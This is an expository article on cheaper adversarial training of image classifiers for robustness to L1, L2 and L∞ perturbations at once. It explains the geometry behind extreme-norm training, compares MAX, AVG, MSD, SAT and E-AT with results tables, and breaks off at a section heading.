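# Cheaper training for robustness to L1, L2 and L∞ attacks at once

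## What multi-norm robustness is and why it is expensive to train

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually test these attacks on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an ordinary network that labelled 95.7% of its test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to zero under attack.

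Researchers who study defences first define a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. It usually includes all changes up to a certain size, but size can be measured in different ways. A classifier that withstands changes that are small by one measure often fails against changes that are small by another. Multi-norm robustness means withstanding changes that are small by any of several measures, or norms, here L1, L2 and L∞, the three most used in the literature.

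### The three norms and their balls

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32×32 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to these numbers. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, its L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (the ordinary Euclidean length), and its L∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The ball of radius ε in a norm contains every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, use the customary radii of ε1 = 12, ε2 = 0.5 and ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and ε1 = 255, ε2 = 2 and ε∞ = 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger photographs.

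At these radii, none of the three balls around a CIFAR-10 image contains another. The L∞ ball lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 3% of the range. If every value changes by the maximum, the absolute changes add up to 96.4, eight times the L1 limit, and the Euclidean length is 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L1 ball lets an attacker change twelve values across their whole range, which is enough to turn four black pixels white. Changing even one value that much is about 32 times the L∞ limit and twice the L2 limit. The L2 ball allows one value to change by half its range, or all of them by a little more than two levels.

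An L1 attack can change a few pixels sharply or make small changes across the whole image. A budget of 12, spread evenly over the image, moves every value by about one level. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far an L1 attack could move any single value and let the attack redistribute its budget under that limit. Across 18 combinations of dataset, undefended network and attack, limits of 32/255 or tighter preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. Their L1 budgets were smaller than usual (4 on CIFAR-10), and results were more mixed on networks with adversarial training. Still, a defence that only detects isolated bright pixels would miss many of the perturbations an L1 budget allows.

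### Adversarial training and the cost of one batch

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S the threat model. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked image instead of the original. Danskin's theorem justifies this substitution, since the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires the exact maximum,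 which no practical attack finds, so it justifies the substitution only loosely. The procedure still works in practice, at least against the norm used in training.

For the inner problem the standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs the loss. Each step begins with a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get its gradient, which tells how quickly the loss would rise with each of the 3,072 values. The attack then moves δ a set distance in the direction of steepest ascent and, if δ has left the ball, returns it to the nearest point inside. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write out both operations for each norm. For L∞, with gradient g and step size α, one step is

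$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

so every value moves by the same amount, up or down, and the clipping cuts off whatever exceeds ε. For L2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks δ if it has grown longer than ε.

L1 attacks are harder to design because the steepest direction changes only the one value with the largest gradient, which is too slow for an attack of a few dozen steps. Practical L1 attacks therefore change many of the values with the largest gradients together. The projection onto the L1 ball then subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. Early versions were still weak. A CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against L1 PGD kept 69.1% accuracy against that attack, but only 7.9%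 once they added other attacks of the same size. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) traced part of this weakness to how attacks handled the limits on pixel values. Older attacks projected onto the L1 ball first and then cut off values below 0 or above 1, which left some of the L1 budget unused. Croce and Hein's attack projects exactly onto the region that satisfies both limits, and it adapts the number of values it changes as it runs.

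That attack belongs to the APGD family, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced for L2 and L∞ in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Plain PGD needs a step size chosen by hand, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. The original form of APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass.

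These passes are what make adversarial training expensive. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs eleven of each, ten to build the perturbed images and one to update the weights. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) generalizes this to T attack steps, which multiply the computation per batch by T + 1. A more precise count gives a somewhat lower factor, because the attack needs gradients only for the image, not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts an ordinary training iteration at the equivalent of 3 forward passes and a ten-step adversarial one at about 27, of which the attack accounts for about 20. The adversarial figure is for a common variant of the loss that also compares predictions on clean and attacked images.

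Many earlier papers tried to reduce the computation this single attack needs. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), seven-step training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics card of the time. To shorten this, the paper took the image gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. Tramèr and Boneh thought it was unclear how to extend such shortcuts to several kinds of perturbation.

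### Union accuracy and the failure of single-norm models

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack in one threat model. For several norms together the stricter measure is union accuracy. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly for every perturbation in all three balls:

$$\text{union accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in B_1 \cup B_2 \cup B_\infty \,\}$$

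Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks the most damaging norm for each image. An image counts as correct only if it withstands the attacks in all three norms, so union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the three robust accuracies. It equals the lowest only when every image that withstands attacks in the norm with the lowest accuracy also withstands attacks in the other two.

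Evaluators can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. They usually use AutoAttack, which also comes from Croce and Hein's 2020 paper. It combines two versions of APGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, which works without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In tests on more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, and the gap exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The 2021 paper added an L1 version. More recently, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built ensembles that matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 of their test defences in L1 at their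 largest compute budget. They also found that the ranking of defences changes considerably with the chosen radius, so a union accuracy applies only to the three radii used to measure it.

Croce and Hein's 2022 paper shows that single-norm training does badly on this measure. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 against one norm at a time, then attacked each resulting model in all three norms with the two APGD versions. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

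| Trained against | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

The L∞ model is the most extreme case, classifying nearly half the images correctly under the attack it trained on but about one in sixteen under L1. The L1 model is weakest against L∞, and its union accuracy equals its L∞ accuracy. The L2 model is a compromise that is weak against both L1 and L∞. Its union accuracy is lower than its accuracy against either, because some images that survive L1 fall to L∞ and vice versa. All three models have respectable L2 accuracy. Averaging over the norms would hide most of these weaknesses, since the L1 model averages 48.8%.

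*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. It also found that worst-case accuracy across norms was lower than accuracy against L∞ attacks alone, by 23.5 percentage points on average.

Tramèr and Boneh use a toy problem to show why protection in one norm can do little in another. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists small L∞ noise, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that feature and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak features resists such concentrated changes, but a tiny L∞ shift applied to all of them reverses the total. They prove that, for suitable radii, no classifier can get its average error over the two attacks below one half, which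 is the error of constant guessing. The trade-off is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10 with smaller radii (4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1), the specialised networks reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy in their own norms, and the best network trained on both reached 61.1% against the union of the two attacks. Without any trade-off, the ceiling would have been 66.2%.

### What training on all three norms costs

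The direct approach is to use the union of the three balls as the threat model in the min-max problem. Three methods do this in different ways, and they are the baselines for methods that need less compute.

MAX, from Tramèr and Boneh, runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

$$\max_{p \in \{1,2,\infty\}} \; \max_{\delta \in B_p} \; L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

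AVG, from the same paper, runs the same three attacks but trains on all the results, replacing the outer maximum with a sum or average over p. This uses every computed attack, but good robustness in two norms can mask poor robustness in the third.

Maini and colleagues objected that each of these attacks is blind to the room the other two balls offer. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation and chooses the norm afresh at every step:

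$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(f_\theta(x+\delta_p), y), \qquad \delta_p = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)$$

where v_p is the steepest step in norm p and P_p the projection onto its ball. They also found MSD easier to tune. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only 10% of the settings they tried for MAX gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD runs passed 50%.

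The three MSD candidates start from the same point and share one gradient, so a step takes a single backward pass. Each candidate needs its own forward pass to see which loss is highest. With ten steps, and counting every pass as equal, a batch comes to roughly this:

| Method | Attack passes (forward + backward) | Update passes | Total | Relative to one norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm | 10 + 10 | 2 | 22 | 1.0 |
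| MSD | 30 + 10 | 2 | 42 | 1.9 |
| MAX | 30 + 30 | 2 | 62 | 2.8 |
| AVG | 30 + 30 | 6 | 66 | 3.0 |

The count leaves out the few extra forward passes MAX uses to compare its three results. It agrees with Croce and Hein's 2022 estimates that MAX takes nearly three times as much computation as single-norm adversarial training, AVG takes about as much as MAX, and MSD takes roughly twice the single-norm amount. Single-norm adversarial training already takes nine to eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

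The compute needed for a full training run is the compute per batch times the number of batches in an epoch (one pass through the training data) times the number of epochs. A method can reduce the compute per batch by running one attack on each batch instead of three. It can also drop a norm altogether if training on the other two gives robustness in that norm as well. Or it can train for fewer epochs by starting from a network that is already robust in one norm.

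## Why training on L1 and L∞ also gives robustness in L2

Of the three norms, L2 is the easiest to leave out of training. Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), from Croce and Hein's 2022 paper, attacks each batch in either L1 or L∞ and never in L2. The resulting networks withstand L2 attacks nearly as well as networks trained against L2 attacks throughout. The explanation comes from the geometry of the L1, L2 and L∞ balls. It is proved for linear classifiers, but for deep networks it is a conjecture with a fair amount of experimental support.

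### The union of the balls and their convex hull

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly under every L1 perturbation of size up to 12 and every L∞ perturbation of size up to 8/255. It then also withstands every L2 perturbation that happens to lie in one of those two balls. The largest L2 ball that fits inside their union therefore gives a radius of L2 robustness that holds for any classifier whatever. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derived this radius for every norm p between 1 and ∞. Their Proposition 3.1 applies when neither ball contains the other, that is, when ε∞ < ε1 < dε∞ for an input of d values:

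$$r_{\text{union}} = \left(\varepsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\right)^{1/p}$$

A perturbation escapes both balls only if at least one value changes by more than ε∞ and all the absolute changes add up to more than ε1. The shortest way to get there is to change one value by ε∞ and spread the rest of the L1 budget evenly over the others. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that means moving one value by eight brightness levels and the other 3,071 by about one level each. The length of this perturbation is

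$$\sqrt{(8/255)^2 + \frac{(12-8/255)^2}{3071}} = \sqrt{0.00098+0.04665} \approx 0.218$$

An L2 attacker with the usual budget of 0.5 can go more than twice as far, so robustness in the union alone would not be enough.

The convex hull of the two balls is larger. It contains every weighted average of a point in one ball and a point in the other. The perturbation just described lies deep inside it. An eighth of the L∞ budget moves every value by one level, and the seven extra levels on the single value cost less than 1% of the L1 budget. For a classifier that withstands the whole hull, the guaranteed radius is the one in Theorem 3.1:

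$$r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} - \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_\infty} \right\rfloor, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For L2, q is also 2. The ratio of the CIFAR-10 radii is 12 ÷ (8/255) = 382.5, so α = 0.5 and

$$r_{\text{hull}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.5-0.5+0.25}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{382.25}} \approx 0.614$$

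Croce and Hein's 2022 paper prints 0.6178 here, but the formula gives 0.6138. The 7 looks like a misprint, and both values are above 0.5.

The terms in α only correct for ε1/ε∞ not being a whole number. Without them, the L2 formula reduces to √(ε1ε∞), the geometric mean of the two radii, which is 0.6136 for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein used this as a rule of thumb when they chose their test radii. The hull radius does not depend on the number of input values, but the union radius shrinks as that number grows. With 3,072 input values, the hull radius can be up to 5.3 times the union radius, when ε1/ε∞ is close to the square root of 3,072, or about 55. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, it is 2.8 times the union radius.

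The two formulas give the following radii for the three datasets in the 2022 paper. The ImageNet row assumes the usual 224×224-pixel input.

| Dataset | ε1 | ε∞ | L2 radius from the union | L2 radius from the hull | L2 radius tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 8/255 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 255 | 4/255 | 0.66 | 2.00 | 2 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.74 | 2 |

On ImageNet, the hull radius is √(255 × 4/255) = 2, which equals the test radius. On MNIST, the hull radius is smaller than the test radius, so training on L1 and L∞ alone should, by this geometric argument, leave a gap in L2 robustness.

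### The proof for linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score w·x + b and goes by its sign. Take a correctly classified image with a positive score m, its margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most damaging L1 perturbation puts its whole budget on the value with the largest weight and lowers the score by ε1‖w‖∞. The most damaging L∞ perturbation moves every value by ε∞ against the sign of its weight and lowers the score by ε∞‖w‖1. A classifier that withstands both must therefore satisfy

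$$m \ge \varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$$

Multiplying the two conditions gives

$$m^2 \;\ge\; \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\|w\|_\infty\|w\|_1 \;\ge\; \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The last step holds because each squared weight is at most its absolute value times the largest absolute weight, and summing over all weights gives ‖w‖2² ≤ ‖w‖∞‖w‖1. The L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖2, so it is at least √(ε1ε∞). With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the correct class's score and each other class's score.

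A classifier with 382 weights equal to 1 and all others equal to 0 comes close to this bound. An L1 attack can lower its score by up to 12, and an L∞ attack by up to 382 × 8/255 = 11.98, so a margin of 12 is just enough against both. The weight vector w has length √382 = 19.54, so the boundary is at an L2 distance of 12/19.54 = 0.614. The shortest L2 attack that reaches it changes each of the 382 values by about 8/255, which almost exactly matches both the L1 and L∞ limits. Adding one more weight of size ½ gives the exact minimum in Theorem 3.1.

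With fewer or more equal weights, the boundary is farther away in L2. With 100 weights, the L1 condition still requires a margin of 12, which puts the boundary at an L2 distance of 1.2. With all 3,072, the L∞ condition requires a margin of 96.4, and the distance is 1.74.

Both conditions are necessary. A classifier that only has to withstand L1 attacks can spread its weight evenly over all 3,072 values with an L1 margin of 12, which puts the boundary only 0.217 away in L2. One that only has to withstand L∞ attacks can rely on a single value with an L∞ margin of 8/255, which puts the boundary 0.031 away in L2.

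### What changes for neural networks

The decision boundary of a linear classifier is flat. If both balls lie on one side of it, so does their convex hull, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of points in the balls. A curved boundary can bend into the part of the hull outside both balls, so a network can label both balls correctly and still mislabel a point in the hull.

Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. These networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions with flat sides and are linear within each one. If a single region contains both balls, it also contains their hull, and the proof applies unchanged. The regions of ordinary trained networks are usually far too small to contain both balls. Croce and Hein nevertheless conjecture that the result holds approximately for neural networks.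 They also suggest that learning to resist attacks in the two extreme norms is the most efficient use of a network's capacity.

Tramèr and Boneh had already studied an attacker who may combine a scaled-down L1 perturbation with a scaled-down L∞ perturbation, provided the two scales add up to 1. The set of all such combinations is exactly the convex hull of the two balls. They proved that this attacker does no more damage than one who must choose a single norm if the classifier is linear, or at least linear within the two balls around each data point. In their toy problem, they found settings where some non-linear classifier withstands the union of the balls but no classifier withstands the combinations. The conjecture therefore cannot hold for every classifier and every dataset, and only experiments can show how well it holds for trained networks.

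Tramèr and Boneh tested the mixtures on their best CIFAR-10 network trained on both L1 and L∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 61.1% against the union and 58.0% against the mixtures, a difference of 31 of the 1,000 test images. They took this small drop as a sign that the network is close to linear near the data. The mixtures test the hull more directly than any L2 attack does, although a stronger mixed attack might widen the gap.

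### Certified training on small networks

Croce and Hein first used the geometry to train networks whose robustness they could prove. Unlike accuracy under attack, a certificate shows that no perturbation in the ball changes the predicted label. Earlier methods could certify a network in L2 or in L∞, but a certificate in one norm guaranteed almost no robustness in the others.

Their method, MMR-Universal, enlarges the linear region around each training image until it contains an L1 ball and an L∞ ball of the desired sizes. Each side of a region is a flat surface V·z + a = 0, and the distance from an image x to that surface is easy to compute in any norm:

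$$d_p(x) = \frac{|V\cdot x + a|}{\|V\|_q}$$

For the L1 distance the denominator is the largest weight, and for the L∞ distance it is the sum of the absolute weights, the same two quantities as in the linear proof. The method computes these distances for the sides of the region and, with a sign that turns negative for misclassified images, for the decision boundaries inside it. It then adds to the training loss, for each of these surfaces, a penalty of the form

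$$\lambda_1 \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{d_1(x)}{\gamma_1}\right) + \lambda_\infty \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{d_\infty(x)}{\gamma_\infty}\right)$$

The penalty disappears once the surface is further away than γ1 in L1 and γ∞ in L∞. Training considers all the decision boundaries but only the nearest sides of the region. The number of sides it considers starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and ends at 5%. No term involves L2, but replacing the radii in Theorem 3.1 with ρ1 and ρ∞, the distances to the nearest surface in L1 and L∞, gives a certified radius for L2 and every other norm between L1 and L∞.

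The experiments used small radii and a small network with two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units. The table shows the share of test images that the network labelled correctly without an attack, under attack in all three norms, and with a certificate for all three norms. The last two columns cover the first 1,000 test images.

| Dataset | Radii (L1, L2, L∞) | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
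|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

None of the other ten training schemes in the comparison gave a certified accuracy above 2% for the union on CIFAR-10. The same network trained with MAX had a higher accuracy under attack, 42.9%, but the verification methods could not certify any image for all three norms.

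The L2 results support the geometric argument. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 36.6% in L1, 36.2% in L∞ and 46.4% in L2, which was not used in training. For the L1 and L∞ radii used here, the hull formula gives an L2 radius of 0.125, slightly above the tested 0.1. The L2 certificates came from separate verification methods that did not rely on the hull formula.

The MMR-Universal network, however, labelled only 53.0% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 64.6% for the MAX network, and its radii are a fourth to a sixth of the customary ones. Croce and Hein acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the approach works only for small networks and relatively small radii. For larger networks, they kept the geometry but gave up the certificates and returned to adversarial training.

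### Tests on deep networks

MAX and MSD both compare the three norms during training, so Croce and Hein could count how often each norm gave the highest loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method, counting images for MAX and individual attack steps for MSD. In both cases L∞ gave the highest loss most often, L1 three to four times less often, and L2 almost never. MAX therefore uses about a third of its attack computation on L2 perturbations that it almost always discards.

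One would expect this if the L2 ball of radius 0.5 lay inside a region that training on the other two attacks already protects. But it only shows that L2 attacks are rarely the worst of the three during training, so a network trained without them still needs to be tested.

To measure L2 robustness over a range of radii, Croce and Hein plotted the share of images that survive FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, at each radius. E-AT's curve is close to those of methods that train on L2 attacks, and to that of a network trained on L2 alone. The accuracies at radius 0.5, measured with APGD, show the size of the differences. The multi-norm and single-norm versions of WideResNet-28-10, a larger convolutional network, used a variant of the training loss that also compares predictions on clean and attacked images.

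| Training | ResNet-18: no attack | ResNet-18: L2 | WideResNet-28-10: no attack | WideResNet-28-10: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0 | 59.7 | 82.6 | 59.7 |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 64.9 | 83.7 | 65.1 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 68.7 | 88.2 | 70.9 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 68.4 | 82.5 | 68.0 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 65.3 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 66.4 | 79.9 | 66.2 |

E-AT matches MAX in L2 robustness, although MAX can use L2 attacks during training. It trails training on L2 alone by 2.3 points on the small network and 4.7 on the large one, because E-AT is less accurate without an attack. Of the images that the small E-AT network labels correctly without an attack, it still labels 81% correctly under the L2 attack, compared with 77% for the network trained on L2 alone.

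The most specific test is whether L2 robustness follows the hull or the union. If the hull matters, L2 robustness should depend on the product of ε1 and ε∞ and hardly at all on their ratio. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an L∞-robust ResNet-18 with E-AT for three epochs at several pairs of radii, all with √(ε1ε∞) at about 0.62. At one end of the range, with an L1 radius of 6 and an L∞ radius of 16/255, the union guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.13. At the other end, with radii of 24 and 4/255, the union formula gives about 0.43 (the paper has 0.44). The L2 curves stayed similar even though the union's guarantee more than tripled. The small drops that did occur came with lower accuracy on unattacked images.

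This result is hard to explain by the union alone. But it is weaker evidence than it could be, because all the networks started from the same network, which already had 59.8% accuracy against L2 attacks. Three epochs may not be enough for their L2 robustness to differ much.

### How much L1 training does alone

E-AT's L2 accuracy may come from the L1 attacks alone, with the L∞ attacks adding nothing. The ResNet-18 results give this simpler explanation some support. Training on L1 alone gives 64.9% accuracy against L2 attacks and E-AT gives 66.4%, a difference of 1.5 points, while each figure varies by about half a point between runs. On the WideResNet, the difference is 1.1 points.

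The linear proof guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.217 for a classifier trained on L1 alone, yet the L1-only network does well at 0.5. The L∞-only network has a guaranteed radius of 0.031 and still reaches 59.7% robust accuracy at 0.5. Adversarial training in either norm evidently gives much more L2 robustness than the worst-case guarantee, so a good L2 score at 0.5 is, by itself, weak evidence that the hull explains the robustness.

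The difference is clearer in larger networks. Croce and Hein fine-tuned several L∞-robust networks on L1 attacks only, on L2 attacks only, and with E-AT. Fine-tuning lasted three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. DeiT-S and XCiT-S are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the networks' accuracy against L2 attacks.

| Network | Before fine-tuning | L1 only | E-AT (L1 and L∞) | L2 only |
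|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.9 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 17.7 | 37.6 | 41.1 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 40.1 | 42.9 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 45.3 | 47.1 | 51.3 | 51.4 |

In every row, E-AT beats L1-only training by three to four points. On ImageNet it comes within half a point of L2 training, although the test radius of 2 leaves no margin under the hull formula. E-AT also beats L1-only training when the starting model is a ResNet-50 already robust in L2, which kept 41.0% after E-AT and 37.1% after L1-only training.

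Training on L1 attacks accounts for much of the L2 robustness, in some cases most of it, and training on L∞ attacks accounts for the rest. The simpler explanation, that L1 training alone produces the L2 robustness, is therefore only partly right. Training on L1 attacks alone is also not a viable way to save compute, because the resulting networks are weak against L∞ attacks.

### Where the shortcut breaks

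The geometric argument for leaving L2 out of training requires the hull radius to be larger than the L2 radius that the classifier has to withstand. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tested what happens as the L2 radius grows. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random weights, with the L1 and L∞ radii fixed at 12 and 8/255, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. Their method, also called RAMP, uses the radii to choose which two norms to train on. The columns in between show the results for E-AT.

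| L2 radius | E-AT: L∞ | E-AT: L2 | E-AT: L1 | E-AT: union | RAMP: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 0.75 | 41.2 | 57.6 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| 1.0 | 41.0 | 47.3 | 52.8 | 40.3 | 44.1 |
| 1.5 | 41.0 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 25.5 | 37.1 |

E-AT does not use the L2 radius in training, so its four rows show the same procedure tested against increasingly strong L2 attacks. Its L2 accuracy declines steadily, with no abrupt change at the hull radius of 0.614. This is expected because that radius is a minimum for images that only just withstand the L1 and L∞ attacks, and many images can withstand stronger ones.

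Union accuracy hardly changes at first as the L2 radius grows. At a radius of 1.0, well outside the hull guarantee, it is still 40.3%, because the model remains least robust to L∞ attacks, and nearly every image it classifies correctly under L∞ attacks is also classified correctly under L2 attacks. The hull condition is therefore stricter than necessary in practice. Somewhere between 1.0 and 1.5, the model becomes least robust to L2 attacks, and every further loss of L2 accuracy then lowers union accuracy too.

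At an L2 radius of 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy drops to 25.5%, while MAX and RAMP, which train on L2 attacks, reach 35.6% and 37.1%. Jiang and Singh attribute the shortfall to E-AT's lack of L2 training examples. But training on L2 examples lowers accuracy on unattacked images, which is about 74.5% for MAX and RAMP and 83.5% for E-AT.

Fine-tuning a network that is already robust in L∞ reduces the effect but does not remove it. E-AT then has 40.2% accuracy against L2 attacks of radius 1.0 and 31.5% at radius 1.5, compared with 36.6% for MAX and 36.9% for RAMP at the larger radius.

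In principle, one could increase the L1 and L∞ radii during training until the hull contained the required L2 ball. To cover an L2 radius of 1.5, the product of the two radii would have to reach 2.25, six times its usual value on CIFAR-10. If the L∞ radius stayed at 8/255, the L1 radius would have to rise from 12 to about 72. That would make the training task much harder. A smaller shortfall, such as the one on MNIST, is easier to fix this way.

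### The shortfall on MNIST and its repair

Tramèr and Boneh found that, on MNIST, training against L∞ attacks makes the first layer ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L∞ attack cannot push them past the threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can, because they may change individual pixels by more, but the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold. Gradient-based attacks therefore have no direction to follow, and the network looks more robust than it is. When Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that need no gradients, one network trained on all three norms kept only 52% accuracy. A network with such thresholds is also far from linear inside the balls, which makes MNIST a hard case for the hull argument.

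Croce and Hein tested at radii of 10, 2 and 0.3 for L1, L2 and L∞. They used the full AutoAttack because its gradient-free part sometimes succeeds on MNIST where the gradient-based attacks fail. They also raised the number of L1 attack steps in training to 50. SAT draws one of the three norms at random for each batch. The table gives averages over several runs, except for AVG, MAX and MSD, which are single networks from Maini and colleagues.

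| Training | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 90.0 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| L2 only | 0.0 | 70.7 | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| L1 only | 0.0 | 45.8 | 77.2 | 0.0 |
| AVG | 58.6 | 60.8 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| MAX | 39.4 | 59.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 |
| MSD | 63.7 | 66.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| SAT | 62.0 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| E-AT | 69.0 | 56.4 | 61.1 | 50.6 |
| L2 only, then 3 epochs of E-AT | 57.5 | 67.8 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
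| L2 only, then 5 epochs of E-AT | 60.6 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 56.2 |

On MNIST, E-AT trained from random weights does better than AVG, MAX and MSD but worse than SAT. L2 is its weakest norm there, at 56.4% against SAT's 65.7%, although it is E-AT's strongest norm on CIFAR-10. The weak L2 result on MNIST agrees with the hull radius of 1.74, which is below the tested radius of 2. E-AT's L2 and union accuracy both have a standard deviation of almost four points, and its best run comes within a point of SAT's best. The L∞ attacks still help in L2, since E-AT's L2 accuracy is more than ten points above that of L1 training alone.

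To close the gap, Croce and Hein started from a network trained on L2 attacks and raised the training radii to 14 for L1 and 0.33 for L∞. At these values the hull formula gives an L2 radius of 2.16, which covers the required 2. The starting network had no L∞ robustness. After five epochs of E-AT, it reached a union accuracy of 56.2% on average and 57.5% in the best run, compared with 53.9% and 55.3% for SAT. It also kept most of its L2 robustness, even though the fine-tuning used no L2 attacks.

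When Croce and Hein trained from random weights with the larger radii, union accuracy got worse, probably because the task had become too hard to learn from scratch. At least part of the improvement must therefore come from the L2-robust starting network, which had already used compute on L2 attacks during its own training.

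## Attacking with one norm per batch: random and error-weighted sampling

Leaving out L2 reduces the number of attacks from three to two, but running both on every batch would still take about twice as much computation as single-norm training. Running only one attack on each batch, and changing the norm from batch to batch, saves more. The norm can be drawn uniformly at random or with a higher probability for the norm in which the network currently makes more errors.

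### SAT: a uniform draw over three norms

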